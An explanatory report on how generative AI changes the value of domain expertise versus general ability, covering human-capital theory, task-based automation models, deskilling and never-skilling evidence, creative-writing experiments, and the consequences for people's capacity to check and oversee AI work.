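# Domain expertise and general ability in work with AI: who gains, who loses skill, and what follows for human oversight

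## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or music on request. In *Augmenting Minds or Automating Skills*, Huang, Jin and Li (2024) reported two randomised experiments on its use in creative work, one on flash fiction (very short stories) and one on song composition. AI raised the value of cognitive ability and education and lowered the value of expertise in the craft. They concluded that generative AI shifts the advantage in creative work from specialised expertise to broad cognitive adaptability.

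The result conflicts with the idea that AI helps weaker workers catch up with stronger ones. Huang and colleagues accept that AI gives more people access to creative tools, but they think that people who reason well and have more schooling get more out of those tools, and that AI therefore widens one kind of inequality.

Whether AI changes which skills produce good creative work is a separate question from the larger worry that AI makes skilled people less skilled and will leave nobody able to check its work. The first question is about who does well with the tool and who does well without it at one point in time. Whether AI makes someone less skilled depends on how their unaided work changes between two dates. Whether a loss of skill matters for human oversight, meaning people who monitor, check, correct or stop an AI system, depends on which skills those people use and whether they are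 the ones losing them. A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the next. For example, when digital cameras replaced film, photographers who could develop prints in a darkroom lost most of the customers for that skill but kept the skill itself.

### General and specific skill

Economists use the term human capital for the skills and knowledge that make a worker productive, and they usually divide it into general and specific human capital. Becker (1994), in *Investment in Human Capital*, defined general training as training that is useful in many firms besides the one that provides it. Specific training raises a worker's productivity more in the firm that provides it than elsewhere. A typical example is teaching new staff how the company works.

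Becker classed skills as general if they were useful at other firms. A doctor who trained at one hospital can use the same skills at another, so the training counts as general, even though it would be of little help in a steel mill. A novelist's craft is general by the same test, since any publisher can use it. Huang and colleagues classify skills by field instead. By "general human capital" they mean cognitive ability and education, which carry over from one field to another, and they contrast it with expertise in a domain such as fiction. Domain expertise in this sense is specific to a field, not a firm, so a reader used to Becker's definition could easily mistake it for general human capital.

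Real skills fall between the extremes anyway. Sanders and Taber (2012), in *Life-Cycle Wage Growth and Heterogeneous Human Capital*, give the case of someone who teaches introductory economics at the University of Wisconsin. The skill moves to another economics department with almost no loss and to a high-school history class with some, and it is worth close to nothing if the economist becomes a ballroom dancer. Sanders and Taber therefore describe a worker by a list of skills and a job by a list of prices, one for each skill. The wage is the sum of every skill multiplied by its price:

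wage = (price 1 × skill 1) + (price 2 × skill 2) + …

The economist Edward Lazear proposes a similar idea in *Firm-Specific Human Capital*. In his account, every skill is general, in that some other firm uses it, and firms differ only in how much weight they give each skill. This fits the AI question because Huang and colleagues in effect propose that the weights change once a worker has AI.

Two words in their conclusion, "adaptability" and "expertise", need some care. They argue that able and educated people gain more because AI makes it easier for such people to adapt and to combine ideas. But a person can do well on a reasoning test and still be slow to take up a new way of working, so evidence that ability matters more with AI is only indirect evidence about adaptability. *The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process* notes that research on who benefits from AI often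 uses task experience, job seniority or even age as a stand-in for expertise. These stand-ins are imperfect, since someone may have spent twenty years in a job without becoming very good at it.

### Automation and augmentation

AI automates a task when it does the task in place of a person, and augments a person when it makes them better at a task they still do. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) gives "translate this into French" as an example of automation and "let's write this report together" as an example of augmentation.

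Most jobs have room for both automation and augmentation. *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, by economists at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, treats each job as a bundle of tasks and divides a nurse's into four groups: tasks that AI leaves unchanged, tasks it augments, tasks it automates and new tasks it creates. For example, a nurse might let software write up the shift notes (automation), use it to look for drug interactions before making her own decision (augmentation), and lift and wash patients as before.

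The balance between augmentation and automation shifts over time. In a sample of a million conversations on the Claude website from November 2025, Anthropic (2026) classed 52% as augmentation and 45% as automation. Three months earlier, automation had been slightly ahead, 49% to 47%. These are shares of conversations, not of working time, and Claude classified the conversations. In its March report, Anthropic (2026) found that coding tasks were still moving from collaborative chat on the website to more automated workflows elsewhere, so the same task in the same occupation can change category within months.

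Whether AI automates or augments work also depends on how large a task one has in mind. Suppose a novelist asks for ten plot outlines, picks one and writes the book. AI has automated the outlining and augmented the novelist. This is one way to explain the pattern that Huang and colleagues describe. If AI takes over the parts of a story where practised writers were ahead, such as structure or clean sentences, and leaves people to choose and combine ideas, then the specialist's advantage shrinks and the quick general thinker's grows, even though both use the same tool for the same task.

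### A test for a shift

A single regression can test the claim. Regression is a statistical method that estimates how much an outcome changes with each of several factors while the others stay fixed. Researchers would measure the general ability and the domain expertise of a group of writers, give a random half of them AI, and ask judges who do not know which half is which to score the stories. They would then fit this equation:

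quality = a + b·AI + c·ability + d·expertise + e·(AI × ability) + f·(AI × expertise) + error

Here AI equals 1 for a writer with access and 0 for a writer without it. Ability and expertise are in standard deviations from the average; a person one standard deviation above the average typically scores higher than about five people in six. The two products are the interactions, and the test depends on their coefficients, e and f. The return to ability is the number of points an extra standard deviation of it adds to a story, which is c without AI and c + e with it. The return to expertise is likewise d without AI and d + f with it. If Huang and colleagues are right, e is positive and f is negative.

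An example with invented numbers shows what that would look like. Without AI, the average story scores 5, one standard deviation of expertise adds 1.0, and the same increase in ability adds 0.4. With AI, the average is 6.5, expertise adds 0.3, and ability adds 0.8. So e is +0.4 and f is −0.7. The specialist in the table is one standard deviation above average in expertise and average in ability. The generalist is average in expertise and one standard deviation above average in ability.

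| Invented example | Score without AI | Score with AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average writer | 5.0 | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| Specialist | 6.0 | 6.8 | 0.8 |
| Generalist | 5.4 | 7.3 | 1.9 |

With AI, the specialist goes from 0.6 ahead to 0.5 behind, although both writers produce better stories than before and neither has lost any skill. Without the AI the next morning, the specialist would score 6.0 again and be back in the lead.

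The two signs alone do not guarantee a flip. If the return to expertise had fallen from 1.0 to 0.8 and the return to ability had risen from 0.4 to 0.5, e would still be positive and f negative, but the specialist would still do better. To conclude that the advantage has moved from one skill to the other, a study has to compare the sizes of the two returns with AI.

Knowing that AI narrowed the gap between strong and weak writers, an effect known as compression, doesn't help much either. In the invented example, if the two traits are unrelated, AI reduces the spread in scores that they produce from about 1.08 points to about 0.85. But the spread would also shrink if both interactions were negative, and AI would then be reducing the advantage from both traits rather than favouring people who are strong in one of them. If an experiment reports only compression, readers can't tell which of these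 happened.

The interactions can also be misread. Researchers can assign AI at random but not expertise, so a negative f might reflect something that tends to come with expertise, such as age or a dislike of the tool. The marking scale alone can also produce a negative f, because experts start near the top and have less room to rise if judges rarely award more than a certain mark.

### Four things that go by the name of deskilling

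A negative f in the regression means devaluation, a fall in the return to a skill, or in its price, while the worker still has the skill. People often call this deskilling, a word that has several other meanings. *Deskilling dilemma* (El Tarhouny and Farghaly, 2026) defines it as a reduction in the skill level that a task requires, and in the next sentence as the gradual erosion of a clinician's independent reasoning. These are different events, because a task can come to require less skill without the clinician losing any.

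The example of devaluation comes from the experiments of Huang and colleagues, in which a practised writer's skill at flash fiction counts for less once everyone has AI.

Job deskilling means that a job loses its more skilled tasks, whether or not the worker's abilities change. In its January report, Anthropic calculated what would remain of various occupations without the tasks that people already bring to Claude. Travel agents would no longer plan and sell tours, which the company's model rates at 13.5 years of schooling, but would still print tickets (12.0 years) and collect payment (11.5 years). A few occupations would lose their less skilled tasks instead. Real estate managers, for example, would no longer keep records but would still negotiate. The calculation only subtracts tasks from a list, and Anthropic does not present it as a forecast.

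Skill atrophy is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. The best-known possible example involves endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study of endoscopists who began routinely using AI to spot polyps. In examinations done without AI, the proportion in which they found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% before the change to 22.4% after it. The study was observational, so something other than lack of practice may explain the fall, but it did measure performance without AI, which is necessary to detect atrophy.

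Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because AI did the work that would have taught it. Riva and colleagues describe an experiment in which 52 software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library, some with an AI assistant and some without. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged about 50% and the others 67%. The developers had not known the library before, so they had no skill in it to lose. The quiz came straight after a 35-minute task, so it shows that the AI group learned less in one sitting, but not that they would lack the skill throughout their careers.

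According to *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, Berzin and Topol introduced never-skilling alongside two other dangers, deskilling (the atrophy of skill) and mis-skilling (when a clinician picks up bad habits from the AI's mistakes).

The wage formula of Sanders and Taber helps to distinguish these processes. Devaluation and job deskilling change the prices of skills, which belong to the job or the market, while atrophy and never-skilling change the amounts of skill, which belong to the worker. If the endoscopists' case is atrophy, they have lost skill that patients still very much need, whereas the fiction writer's skill is intact but earns less. A fall in price can plausibly lead to a loss of skill, because people have less reason to practise or learn what no longer pays, but each step needs its own evidence. Pay data and experiments in which people use AI provide evidence about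 prices. Evidence about amounts has to come from measuring retained skill, which is what a person can do without AI after a period of working with it. The first principle of Riva and colleagues is that good performance with assistance is not evidence of lasting competence.

### Oversight and the two kinds of developer

The distinction matters in practice because human oversight can depend on a skill that no longer earns much in production. A hospital may stop paying doctors to read every scan themselves and still want someone who can tell when the software has misread one. *Ontological deskilling* describes research on physicians in which AI moves them from carrying out a task to monitoring it, while their chances to practise and be corrected disappear. If monitoring requires the old skill but does not exercise it, the people who need the skill could lose it. Riva and colleagues suspect that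 the capacities for supervising and correcting AI may be among the first to erode, though this would not hold wherever checking a result takes a different and easier skill than producing one.

The word "developers" covers two groups whose exposure may differ. The first is people who write software, for any employer. The second is the staff of companies that build AI models. Many of them write software, but many others sell, handle contracts, test models or decide on releases. A programmer at a bank who reviews AI-written code oversees one product of a model, while staff at an AI company may have to oversee the model itself.

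*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), the company's study of its own workforce, found that hiring managers were putting more weight on autonomy and judgment relative to technical domain expertise. This looks like the shift Huang and colleagues describe, though in a very different kind of work. It is evidence of how the company values different skills when hiring, but not of whether anyone there has become a worse engineer. The study also reports a finding more directly relevant to oversight, that even non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything their AI agents produce.

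## What economic theory predicts about expertise and automation

If employers put less weight on technical expertise, as Anthropic's hiring managers have begun to do, people have less reason to acquire it. How strongly they respond depends partly on who pays for their training, a question Becker studied.

### Who pays for training

Suppose a hospital teaches a doctor a technique that every other hospital also values. Rival hospitals will offer a salary that reflects the new skill, and the first hospital must match them or lose the doctor. In a competitive labour market, it therefore can't recover the cost of the training and won't pay for it. The doctor pays instead, usually by accepting a lower salary while learning. If the skill is useful only at that hospital, such as knowing its record system, no rival will bid for it. The hospital can then pay for the training and recover the cost by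 paying the doctor a little less than the trained doctor's work is worth there. Since the doctor might still quit, Becker expected the two sides to share the costs and the gains.

Field expertise such as endoscopy or fiction writing is mostly general in Becker's sense, so learners pay much of the cost of acquiring it. In an example with invented figures, a trainee gives up $10,000 a year for three years and then earns $4,000 a year more than an untrained worker for twenty years. Ignoring interest, the training costs $30,000 and brings in $80,000. If AI cuts the expected premium to $1,000 a year, the training brings in only $20,000 and is no longer worth the cost. The same is true if the premium stays at $4,000 but the trainee expects AI to take over the work after five years. In both cases experienced workers keep their skill, but fewer newcomers find it worth acquiring. This can happen before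 AI is any good at the work, because trainees decide based on what they expect AI to do. AI can also encourage training by making it cheaper. If a good AI tutor cut the three years to one, the training would again bring in more than it cost.

Trainees usually cover part of the cost of their training by doing simple work while they learn. If AI does that work more cheaply, someone has to make up the difference. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) describes a model by the economist Enrique Ide in which firms automate entry-level tasks, leaving novices with less of the contact through which they learn experts' unwritten knowledge. By Becker's logic, trainees could keep their places by accepting even lower pay, but many can't afford to, and they may not trust the employer to train them in return. *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*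 (Althoff and Reichardt, 2026) notes that a worker would in principle accept a lower wage for tasks that teach more. Its own model rules this bargain out because the employer assigns the tasks and the worker can't enforce a promise of instructive work.

### Which tasks the machine takes

Becker's argument takes the return to a skill as given. To predict how automation changes that return, Autor and Thompson's *Expertise* looks at the tasks that people still do after others are automated.

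One economic model ranks tasks by the expertise they require and assumes that a worker can do any task at or below their own level but none above it. An occupation bundles tasks from several levels, and everyone in it has to do all the tasks that machines don't do. Professionals file their own travel claims, for instance, because only the traveller knows what each expense was for. The hardest remaining task therefore determines who can enter the occupation, while the easier tasks take up time that an expert could spend on expert work. Once a machine takes over a task, nobody needs the expertise to do it.

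A hypothetical occupation has four tasks, which require expertise of 2, 3, 6 and 9 on a scale from 0 to 10. Workers' expertise is spread evenly across the same scale, so 10% of them reach level 9 and 40% reach level 6.

| Invented example | Before AI | AI takes the hardest task | AI takes the easiest task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks left | 2, 3, 6, 9 | 2, 3, 6 | 3, 6, 9 |
| Average expertise | 5.0 | 3.7 | 6.0 |
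| Level needed to enter | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| Workers who qualify | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| Wage, relative to other jobs | | falls | rises |
| Employment, relative to other jobs | | rises | falls |

When AI takes the hardest task, people at levels 6 to 9 can enter, and their arrival pushes the wage down. This devalues the skill of a worker at level 9, who can still do the old task as well as before but gets no extra pay for it. When AI takes the easiest task, the same 10% qualify, but they spend more time on work that few people can do, so they produce and earn more.

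The fall in employment in the last column is only relative to occupations that have opened to more workers. Autor and Thompson also argue that rising expertise shrinks the pool of qualified workers, but in their formal model the hardest remaining task determines who qualifies, so removing an easy task doesn't shrink the pool. In the example, the pool would shrink only if the job also gained a task above level 9. In their data, they use an occupation's average expertise as a proxy for its maximum.

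The results also depend on other assumptions. Customers must respond to cheaper output by spending more on it, or higher productivity could cut employment by itself. Workers in the model neither gain nor lose expertise. Automation must also remove the need for the expertise completely. If someone at level 9 must still check the machine's work, a level-9 task remains in the bundle and still keeps out less expert workers.

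### Evidence from four decades of US occupations

Computers took over routine work from both accounting clerks and stock clerks, with opposite effects on employment and pay. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving. Between 1980 and 2018, the number of US bookkeepers and accounting and auditing clerks fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. Stock and inventory clerks lost some of their more expert tasks, such as computing prices, and kept the counting and shelving. Their number grew from 538,000 to 1.48 million, and their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

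To see whether this pattern was general, Autor and Thompson measured expertise across occupations using the vocabulary of official task descriptions. They assumed that experts use rare words that belong to one subject. "Elasticity" counts as an expert word because it nearly always signals economics, while "pernicious" doesn't count because, though rare, it appears in many subjects. They then compared descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to find which tasks each occupation had lost, kept or gained.

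Across 303 occupations, a rise of one standard deviation in the expertise of an occupation's tasks was associated with an 18% rise in wages, holding the number of tasks constant. A rise of a tenth of a standard deviation was associated with a 5.1% fall in employment. But having 10% more tasks was associated with about 3% higher wages and 14% higher employment. Pay in an occupation that loses tasks can therefore rise or fall, depending on which tasks it loses.

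But a full standard deviation is a very large change. The average expertise of US employment rose by less than a hundredth of a standard deviation per decade, and even in clerical work by only about three hundredths, though increases and decreases partly cancel out in these averages. Autor and Thompson also couldn't say with confidence how much of a fall in wages came from lower pay for existing workers and how much from less expert people joining. The data are consistent with devaluation, but they don't establish that a given experienced clerk ended up poorer.

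To get closer to cause and effect, Autor and Thompson calculated how each occupation's average expertise would have changed if it had lost all the routine tasks it had in 1977. Wages rose by about 5% for every standard deviation of predicted gain in expertise. Employment showed no clear relationship to that gain until they excluded four occupations where employment had collapsed, including telephone operators and office machine operators. They excluded these jobs because they didn't fit the model's assumption that every job keeps some simple tasks machines can't do. This exception matters for AI because if it can take over nearly all of a job, the people in that job may get neither the higher wage nor the extra employment.

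### When AI makes a task easier

AI can also lower the skill a task requires while still leaving it to a person. Althoff and Reichardt call this simplification. In the four-task example, suppose AI guidance lowers the hardest task from level 9 to level 5. People still do all four tasks, but anyone at level 6 can now enter, just as if AI had automated the hardest one.

Althoff and Reichardt built a model of the whole US labour market that includes all three channels: automation, augmentation and simplification. They estimated it using career data from a long-running survey of Americans, and asked several language models to rate how AI could affect each task. In their scenario of moderate progress, average wages rise by 28%, and the ratio of high wages (the 90th percentile) to low wages (the 10th) falls by 24%. Simplification causes most of the fall in this ratio, while automation and augmentation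 cause most of the growth in average wages. When they account for less skilled workers finding it harder to adopt AI, the ratio still falls by 15%, but average wages rise by only 0.3%.

Their estimates count against the idea that general ability gains value whatever happens to expertise. Verbal skill, which is useful in many jobs, loses the most value, while mathematical and manual skills keep much of theirs. Degrees in engineering and architecture gain value, and degrees in law and philosophy lose it. These projections depend on the language models' ratings, but they show that AI can make a skill plentiful even if it is useful in many fields.

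In the model, simplification also lowers average skill over time, because workers learn by doing tasks that are slightly too hard for them and learn less from easier ones. This decline offsets part of the growth.

### Execution and judgement

Autor and Thompson put all expertise on one scale, so they cannot separate skill at carrying out work from skill at deciding what is worth doing. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, divide ability into three parts. Implementation skill is how well someone turns effort into results, such as accurate drawings or clean sentences. Opportunity judgement is the ability to notice that something could be better. Payoff judgement is knowing what to do with a result, as when a doctor who has a diagnosis knows which treatment to give.

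In their model, a person improves a piece of work in rounds. Each round begins only if the person spots an opportunity, and the process ends when they fail to find one. The tool makes each attempt cheaper or more likely to succeed. With the simple functions that Agrawal and colleagues use to study inequality, a worker's output is worth

value = G × (k·s + t/s)

where s is implementation skill, t is the quality of the tool, G grows with opportunity judgement, and k depends on payoff judgement and the value of each improvement. The tool's contribution is t/s, so people with less implementation skill get a bigger boost. G multiplies everything, so people who spot more opportunities use the tool more often. The table sets k to 4 and the quality of the tool to 0.5.

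| Invented example | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Weak at execution, ordinary judgement (s = 0.5, G = 1) | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Strong at execution, ordinary judgement (s = 1, G = 1) | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Strong at execution, good judgement (s = 1, G = 2) | 8.0 | 9.0 |

The gap due to execution narrows from 2.0 to 1.5, and the gap due to judgement widens from 4.0 to 4.5. But good judgement still doubles output, so whether inequality has grown here depends on how one measures it.

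If workers differ a lot in execution and less in judgement, inequality across the workforce falls at first as the tool improves, then rises again. If they differ only in opportunity judgement, inequality rises from the start. The tool's benefit to people with good payoff judgement is less certain, because people put in less effort when they have a tool. If they cut their effort so much that their results get worse, good payoff judgement benefits them less.

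Few studies measure these abilities separately. Agrawal and colleagues cite an experiment by Roldán-Monés at a university debating competition, where AI helped weaker debaters with clarity and stronger ones with rhetoric and refutation. They suggest that clarity reflects execution, while rhetoric and refutation reflect judgement. This is plausible, but the experiment was not designed to test it.

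An endoscopist's judgement about which patch of tissue deserves a second look comes from thousands of examinations. Where judgement comes from practice in the field, as it does here, the model predicts a gain for experts. The model would give the result that Huang and colleagues found if judgement were instead a matter of general ability and execution a matter of domain expertise.

Skill in using AI may matter too. *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) models a case where using AI well takes special expertise. In the model, productivity gains are larger and the harm to wage equality is smaller when more people have that expertise.

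### AI as an assistant and as a worker

Some economists model a firm as a hierarchy of knowledge, in which less knowledgeable workers try to solve problems and pass the ones they can't solve to someone who knows more. Ide and Talamàs added AI to such a hierarchy. In their model, according to *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (Quispe and Xu, 2026), AI that works autonomously mainly benefits the most knowledgeable people, while AI that only assists mainly benefits the least knowledgeable.

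In rough terms, an AI assistant lets a junior solve problems that used to go to an expert, so the firm needs fewer experts for each junior. Autonomous AI replaces the junior, but the problems it can't solve still go to an expert, who can now draw on a large supply of inexpensive AI labor. The expert's gain therefore depends on having knowledge that the AI lacks.

Quispe and Xu apply a related idea to programming languages. A developer's knowledge of one language is specific to tasks in that language, and an AI agent can supply that knowledge for other languages. The developer still has to specify the work and verify the result, and in the model the agent's output is worth nothing to someone who can't. These requirements favour an ability that carries over between languages. In data on 5,346 developers, the number of languages a person worked in rose by 2.5 in the month they began using Claude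 Code, from an average of 0.9 before. Some of them probably adopted it because they were about to start a project in a new language, so the tool may not have caused the whole rise. Quispe and Xu say that these developers can deliver work in more languages, not that they have learned them.

### When checking costs more than doing

All the models so far leave some judgement or expertise to people. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, object that AI agents are acquiring the judgement that Agrawal and colleagues reserve for people. They think the scarce resource will be verification, meaning people's capacity to check what an agent did and take responsibility for it. The cost of automating a task falls as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow, but the cost of checking it depends on human time and experience and falls much more slowly, if at all. The amount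 of work AI can do therefore grows faster than the amount people can afford to check.

Firms may decide not to check an AI agent's work. Suppose, for illustration, that reviewing an agent's report costs $50, and skipping the review leads to errors that cost the firm $20 on average and other people $100. The firm saves $30 by skipping the review, but society as a whole loses $70. Making the firm liable for the full damage would reverse its decision, which is why Catalini and colleagues recommend liability rules.

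They expect the number of people who can check work to shrink for two reasons. Experts learned by doing routine work, so automating entry-level jobs removes the practice that would have produced the next generation. Meanwhile, senior staff write down what they know, producing the data that train their replacements. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* raises a similar worry that the economy will depend on a small number of experts whose successors nobody is training. Becker's argument helps explain why firms might let this happen even if they foresee it. The ability to check work is useful to many employers, so a firm that trains a junior employee may lose that person to a competitor.

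The conclusion holds only if checking stays expensive, routine work remains the main way to learn to check, and firms escape part of the cost of their errors. Each of these conditions can fail. A test suite can check some code in seconds, and Catalini and colleagues say early AI products succeeded where users could judge the output at a glance. They also think simulated practice with AI could train people faster than the old apprenticeships. They are more sceptical about using AI to check AI, since two systems with the same blind spots will miss the same errors.

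### When good advice reduces learning

The model of Acemoglu and colleagues starts with a person whose decisions require two kinds of knowledge. A doctor, for example, has to know how diseases work, which all doctors know, and what is wrong with a particular patient. Acemoglu and colleagues call the shared kind "general knowledge". It includes textbook medicine, so in this report's terms it is mostly domain expertise that a community holds in common, and it has little to do with general ability, which is a trait of a person.

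When people work to learn about their own case, they also add a little to shared knowledge, as when a programmer fixes a rare bug and posts the solution online. They decide how much effort to make based on their own benefit and ignore the benefit to others. If AI gives them accurate advice about their case, they sensibly make less effort. Their own decisions may well improve, but they contribute less to shared knowledge.

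The stock also goes out of date, because the world changes. Acemoglu and colleagues measure it as precision, which is high when people's shared beliefs are close to the truth, and it develops like this:

next stock = 1 / (change in the world + 1 / (current stock + contributions from effort))

Suppose the stock of shared knowledge is 2, effort contributes 2, and change in the world counts for 0.25. The next stock is 1 / (0.25 + 1/(2 + 2)) = 2, so it holds steady. If AI cuts the contribution from effort to 1, the next stock is 1 / (0.25 + 1/(2 + 1)), or about 1.7, and if the contribution stayed at 1, the stock would eventually settle near 1.6. But it may fall further, because shared knowledge makes effort worthwhile. A doctor who understands diseases less well gains less from examining the patient closely, so effort falls again and the stock falls too.

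Whether the decline stops depends on how sharply people cut their effort. Acemoglu and colleagues find that knowledge can collapse to nothing only if the elasticity of effort is above 4, meaning that a 1% fall in the reward for extra effort reduces effort by more than 4%. In that case, a community's knowledge falls to zero if it starts too low, or from any starting point if the AI is accurate enough. With an elasticity below 4, knowledge still declines as AI gets more accurate, but for any given accuracy it levels off above zero. They find that in both cases, under one further technical condition, increasing the AI's accuracy beyond some level makes people worse off in the long run. They also find that better ways of pooling what people learn always help.

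*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) criticizes summaries of the model that leave out the condition about elasticity, as they often do. The condition is demanding, and Acemoglu and colleagues note that professions with compulsory training, such as medicine, probably have less elastic effort. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model assumes everyone in a generation is identical and that generations don't overlap. Each generation inherits the shared stock, but the model leaves out older experts who teach and people who learn for pleasure, who would slow a decline.

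The model also assumes that AI adds nothing to shared knowledge. That looks less safe as AI begins to contribute to research, and Acemoglu and colleagues mention its role in designing proteins. In an extension where AI generates some new knowledge, the stock of shared knowledge falls to a low level instead of zero. Riva and colleagues call the collapse a theoretical possibility that nobody has observed in an organisation, which seems right. Each generation in the model learns less than the one before, but nobody forgets anything, so the model describes a kind of never-skilling and offers no evidence of atrophy.

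### What decides who gains

Theory predicts that general ability will become more valuable if AI does the parts of the work that need knowledge of the field, people still choose the goals and specify what they want, and an outsider can check the results. Quispe and Xu's developers come close to meeting these conditions when they can check code by seeing whether it runs. If only specialists can tell good output from bad, they regain the advantage.

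Experts gain if AI automates the easier part of their work and the hard part still keeps others out, but the gain may not last. Suppose AI automates the level-2 task in the four-task occupation, then the level-3 task and then the level-6 task. The expert's wage rises each time. When AI automates the level-9 task, the wage drops suddenly to what anyone can earn. Autor and Thompson prove that wages follow this path in their model, so years of rising pay for experts are no evidence that AI will stop short of their hardest task.

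Both groups lose some of their advantage if AI simplifies reasoning as well as craft, as the estimates for verbal skill suggest, or if it takes over judgement, as Catalini and colleagues expect. Both interactions in the regression that tests for a shift would then be negative. Average output could still rise a great deal, and the least skilled workers could gain most. Both groups could also lose more slowly, if pay for skill holds up for a while but fewer people do the work that builds that skill.

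Even if AI supplies the craft of a story, Huang and colleagues' result follows from these models only if the writer's remaining choices depend more on reasoning than on practice. Practised writers may also be better at recognising a good AI-written story, and only experiments can settle how much of that ability comes from practice.

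## Laboratory experiments on creative tasks

### The two experiments of Huang, Jin and Li

Huang, Jin and Li tested their idea in flash fiction and song composition. A pattern that appears in both is less likely to be peculiar to one, although both forms are short. They explain the pattern by combining human capital theory with the distinction between automation and augmentation. In their account, AI automates what specialists have practised and augments people with strong general abilities.

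Their abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size. The interaction with ability is positive and the one with expertise is negative, but these signs alone don't establish that a generalist with AI now beats a specialist with AI.

Cognitive ability and education, the two traits Huang and colleagues name, are only indirect evidence about adaptability. A direct test would switch the task or the tool halfway through and measure who recovers fastest. *How and for whom using generative AI affects creativity* (Sun et al., 2025) provides slightly more direct evidence. In its workplace trial, AI helped most when employees had good metacognitive strategies, meaning habits of planning and checking their own thinking.

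AI may affect inequality by education and inequality by cognitive ability differently. *Equalizer or amplifier?* (Bigoni, Ichino and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that computers increased inequality by education but reduced it by cognitive ability. If AI does the same, an experiment that combines the two traits in a single score could find almost no change because the effects offset each other. Education also brings practice at writing and perhaps more experience with software, and experimenters cannot assign it at random. If graduates benefit more from AI, the reason could be either kind of experience or other differences between graduates and non-graduates.

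### Who does well when everyone has AI

*Generative AI Does Not Erase Individual Differences in Human Creativity* reports two studies, with 442 people in total, that gave everyone the same AI and compared how well they did with it. In Study 1, people who wrote more original stories on their own also wrote better stories with GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, with a coefficient of .42. In Study 2, the researchers measured people's general creativity, and their intelligence using tests of reasoning and knowledge, then gave them quite different creative tasks to do with AI. The coefficients for performance on those tasks were .39 for creativity and .35 for intelligence.

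These coefficients are in standard deviations, so a person one standard deviation above average in unaided writing scored, on average, 0.42 standard deviations above average with AI. This substantial relationship counts against the idea that AI makes everyone equally good.

A study of people who all work with AI estimates only the return to each of these traits with AI, which is c + e in the regression. It can't separate c from e, so the coefficients can't show whether AI raised or lowered that return. If the sum is 0.8 points, ability may have added 0.4 points before AI, in which case AI doubled its value, or 1.2 points, in which case AI cut its value by a third.

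Even a comparison with a second coefficient, from people working without AI, could mislead if both are in standard deviations. In an invented example, one standard deviation of ability adds 0.5 points to a story's score without AI, and scores have a standard deviation of 1.0, so the coefficient is .50. With AI, it adds only 0.3 points, but scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, so the coefficient is 0.3 / 0.5, or .60. The coefficient rises even though ability adds 40% fewer points. To measure how AI changes the return to ability, a study has to compare the effects in points.

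The researchers conclude only that AI "may preserve" individual differences. UConn Today's *Neag School Researcher Finds That Human Creativity Still Matters* (2026), an article about the work of the educational psychologist James Kaufman, makes the stronger claim that AI can amplify existing differences in skill, judgment and expertise. Supporting that claim requires comparing the size of those differences with and without AI.

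In the two studies, intelligence mattered with AI, as Huang and colleagues would expect, but so did skill at writing an original story. In Study 2, general creativity had a slightly larger coefficient than intelligence. These results suggest that AI has not made creative skill nearly worthless, because the coefficients should then have been close to zero. The skill could still have lost value if its coefficient was much higher before AI. Writing an original story in a test also draws on general ability as well as craft, so the coefficient doesn't reflect craft alone.

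The researchers also found that creativity with AI was a separate trait from creativity without it. Some people did consistently better with AI than their unaided work would predict, and others did worse. Those who did better may be more adaptable or have more experience with chatbots.

### When AI supplies the ideas

An earlier experiment did include people who worked without AI, and it found that the less creative gained most from AI. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Each person first took a creativity test that asks for ten words as different from one another as possible. One group then wrote without AI, a second could ask the language model GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Another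 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had had access to AI.

Stories by writers who could request up to five AI ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness than stories written without AI. Usefulness meant that a story suited its readers and might grow into a publishable book. With a single idea, the gains were 5.4% and 3.7%. Among people with low scores on the creativity test, access to five ideas raised novelty by 10.7% and usefulness by 11.5%, and readers found the stories up to 22.6% more enjoyable. High scorers wrote well in every group and gained little from AI. With AI ideas, low and high scorers' stories were rated about equally. Both had asked for ideas equally often, so the low scorers didn't catch up by using the tool more.

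A trait that is useful in many kinds of work lost its value here, which looks like the opposite of what Huang and colleagues found, but the trait is neither reasoning ability nor education. The test measures how far apart a person's associations are, and GPT-4 supplied story ideas, so the tool provided roughly what low scorers lacked. This fits the economists' task models, in which a skill loses value when a machine supplies what the skill used to supply. It suggests that whether a trait is general or specific may matter less than whether the AI in the experiment does the part of the work that the trait helps with.

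Differences in how freely people could work with the tool may also explain why creative ability still predicted results with GPT-4o but hardly mattered in Doshi and Hauser's experiment. Doshi and Hauser's writers could get at most five ready-made ideas and couldn't ask for changes or argue with the model, so skill at using it could make little difference.

The stories written with AI ideas were also more similar to one another. Doshi and Hauser used software to represent each story's content as a list of numbers, then measured how close it was to the average of the other stories in its group. Access to one AI idea raised this similarity by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. The scores of stories written without AI spanned 8.1 points, so these increases are about a tenth of that range.

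Each rater judged only a handful of stories, so the ratings may undervalue writers, some of them experts, whose stories are unlike the others. Someone who reads six stories can't tell that one of them has a plot that appears in fifty others. An editor with three hundred submissions would notice the repetition and would probably pay more for a writer who avoided that plot.

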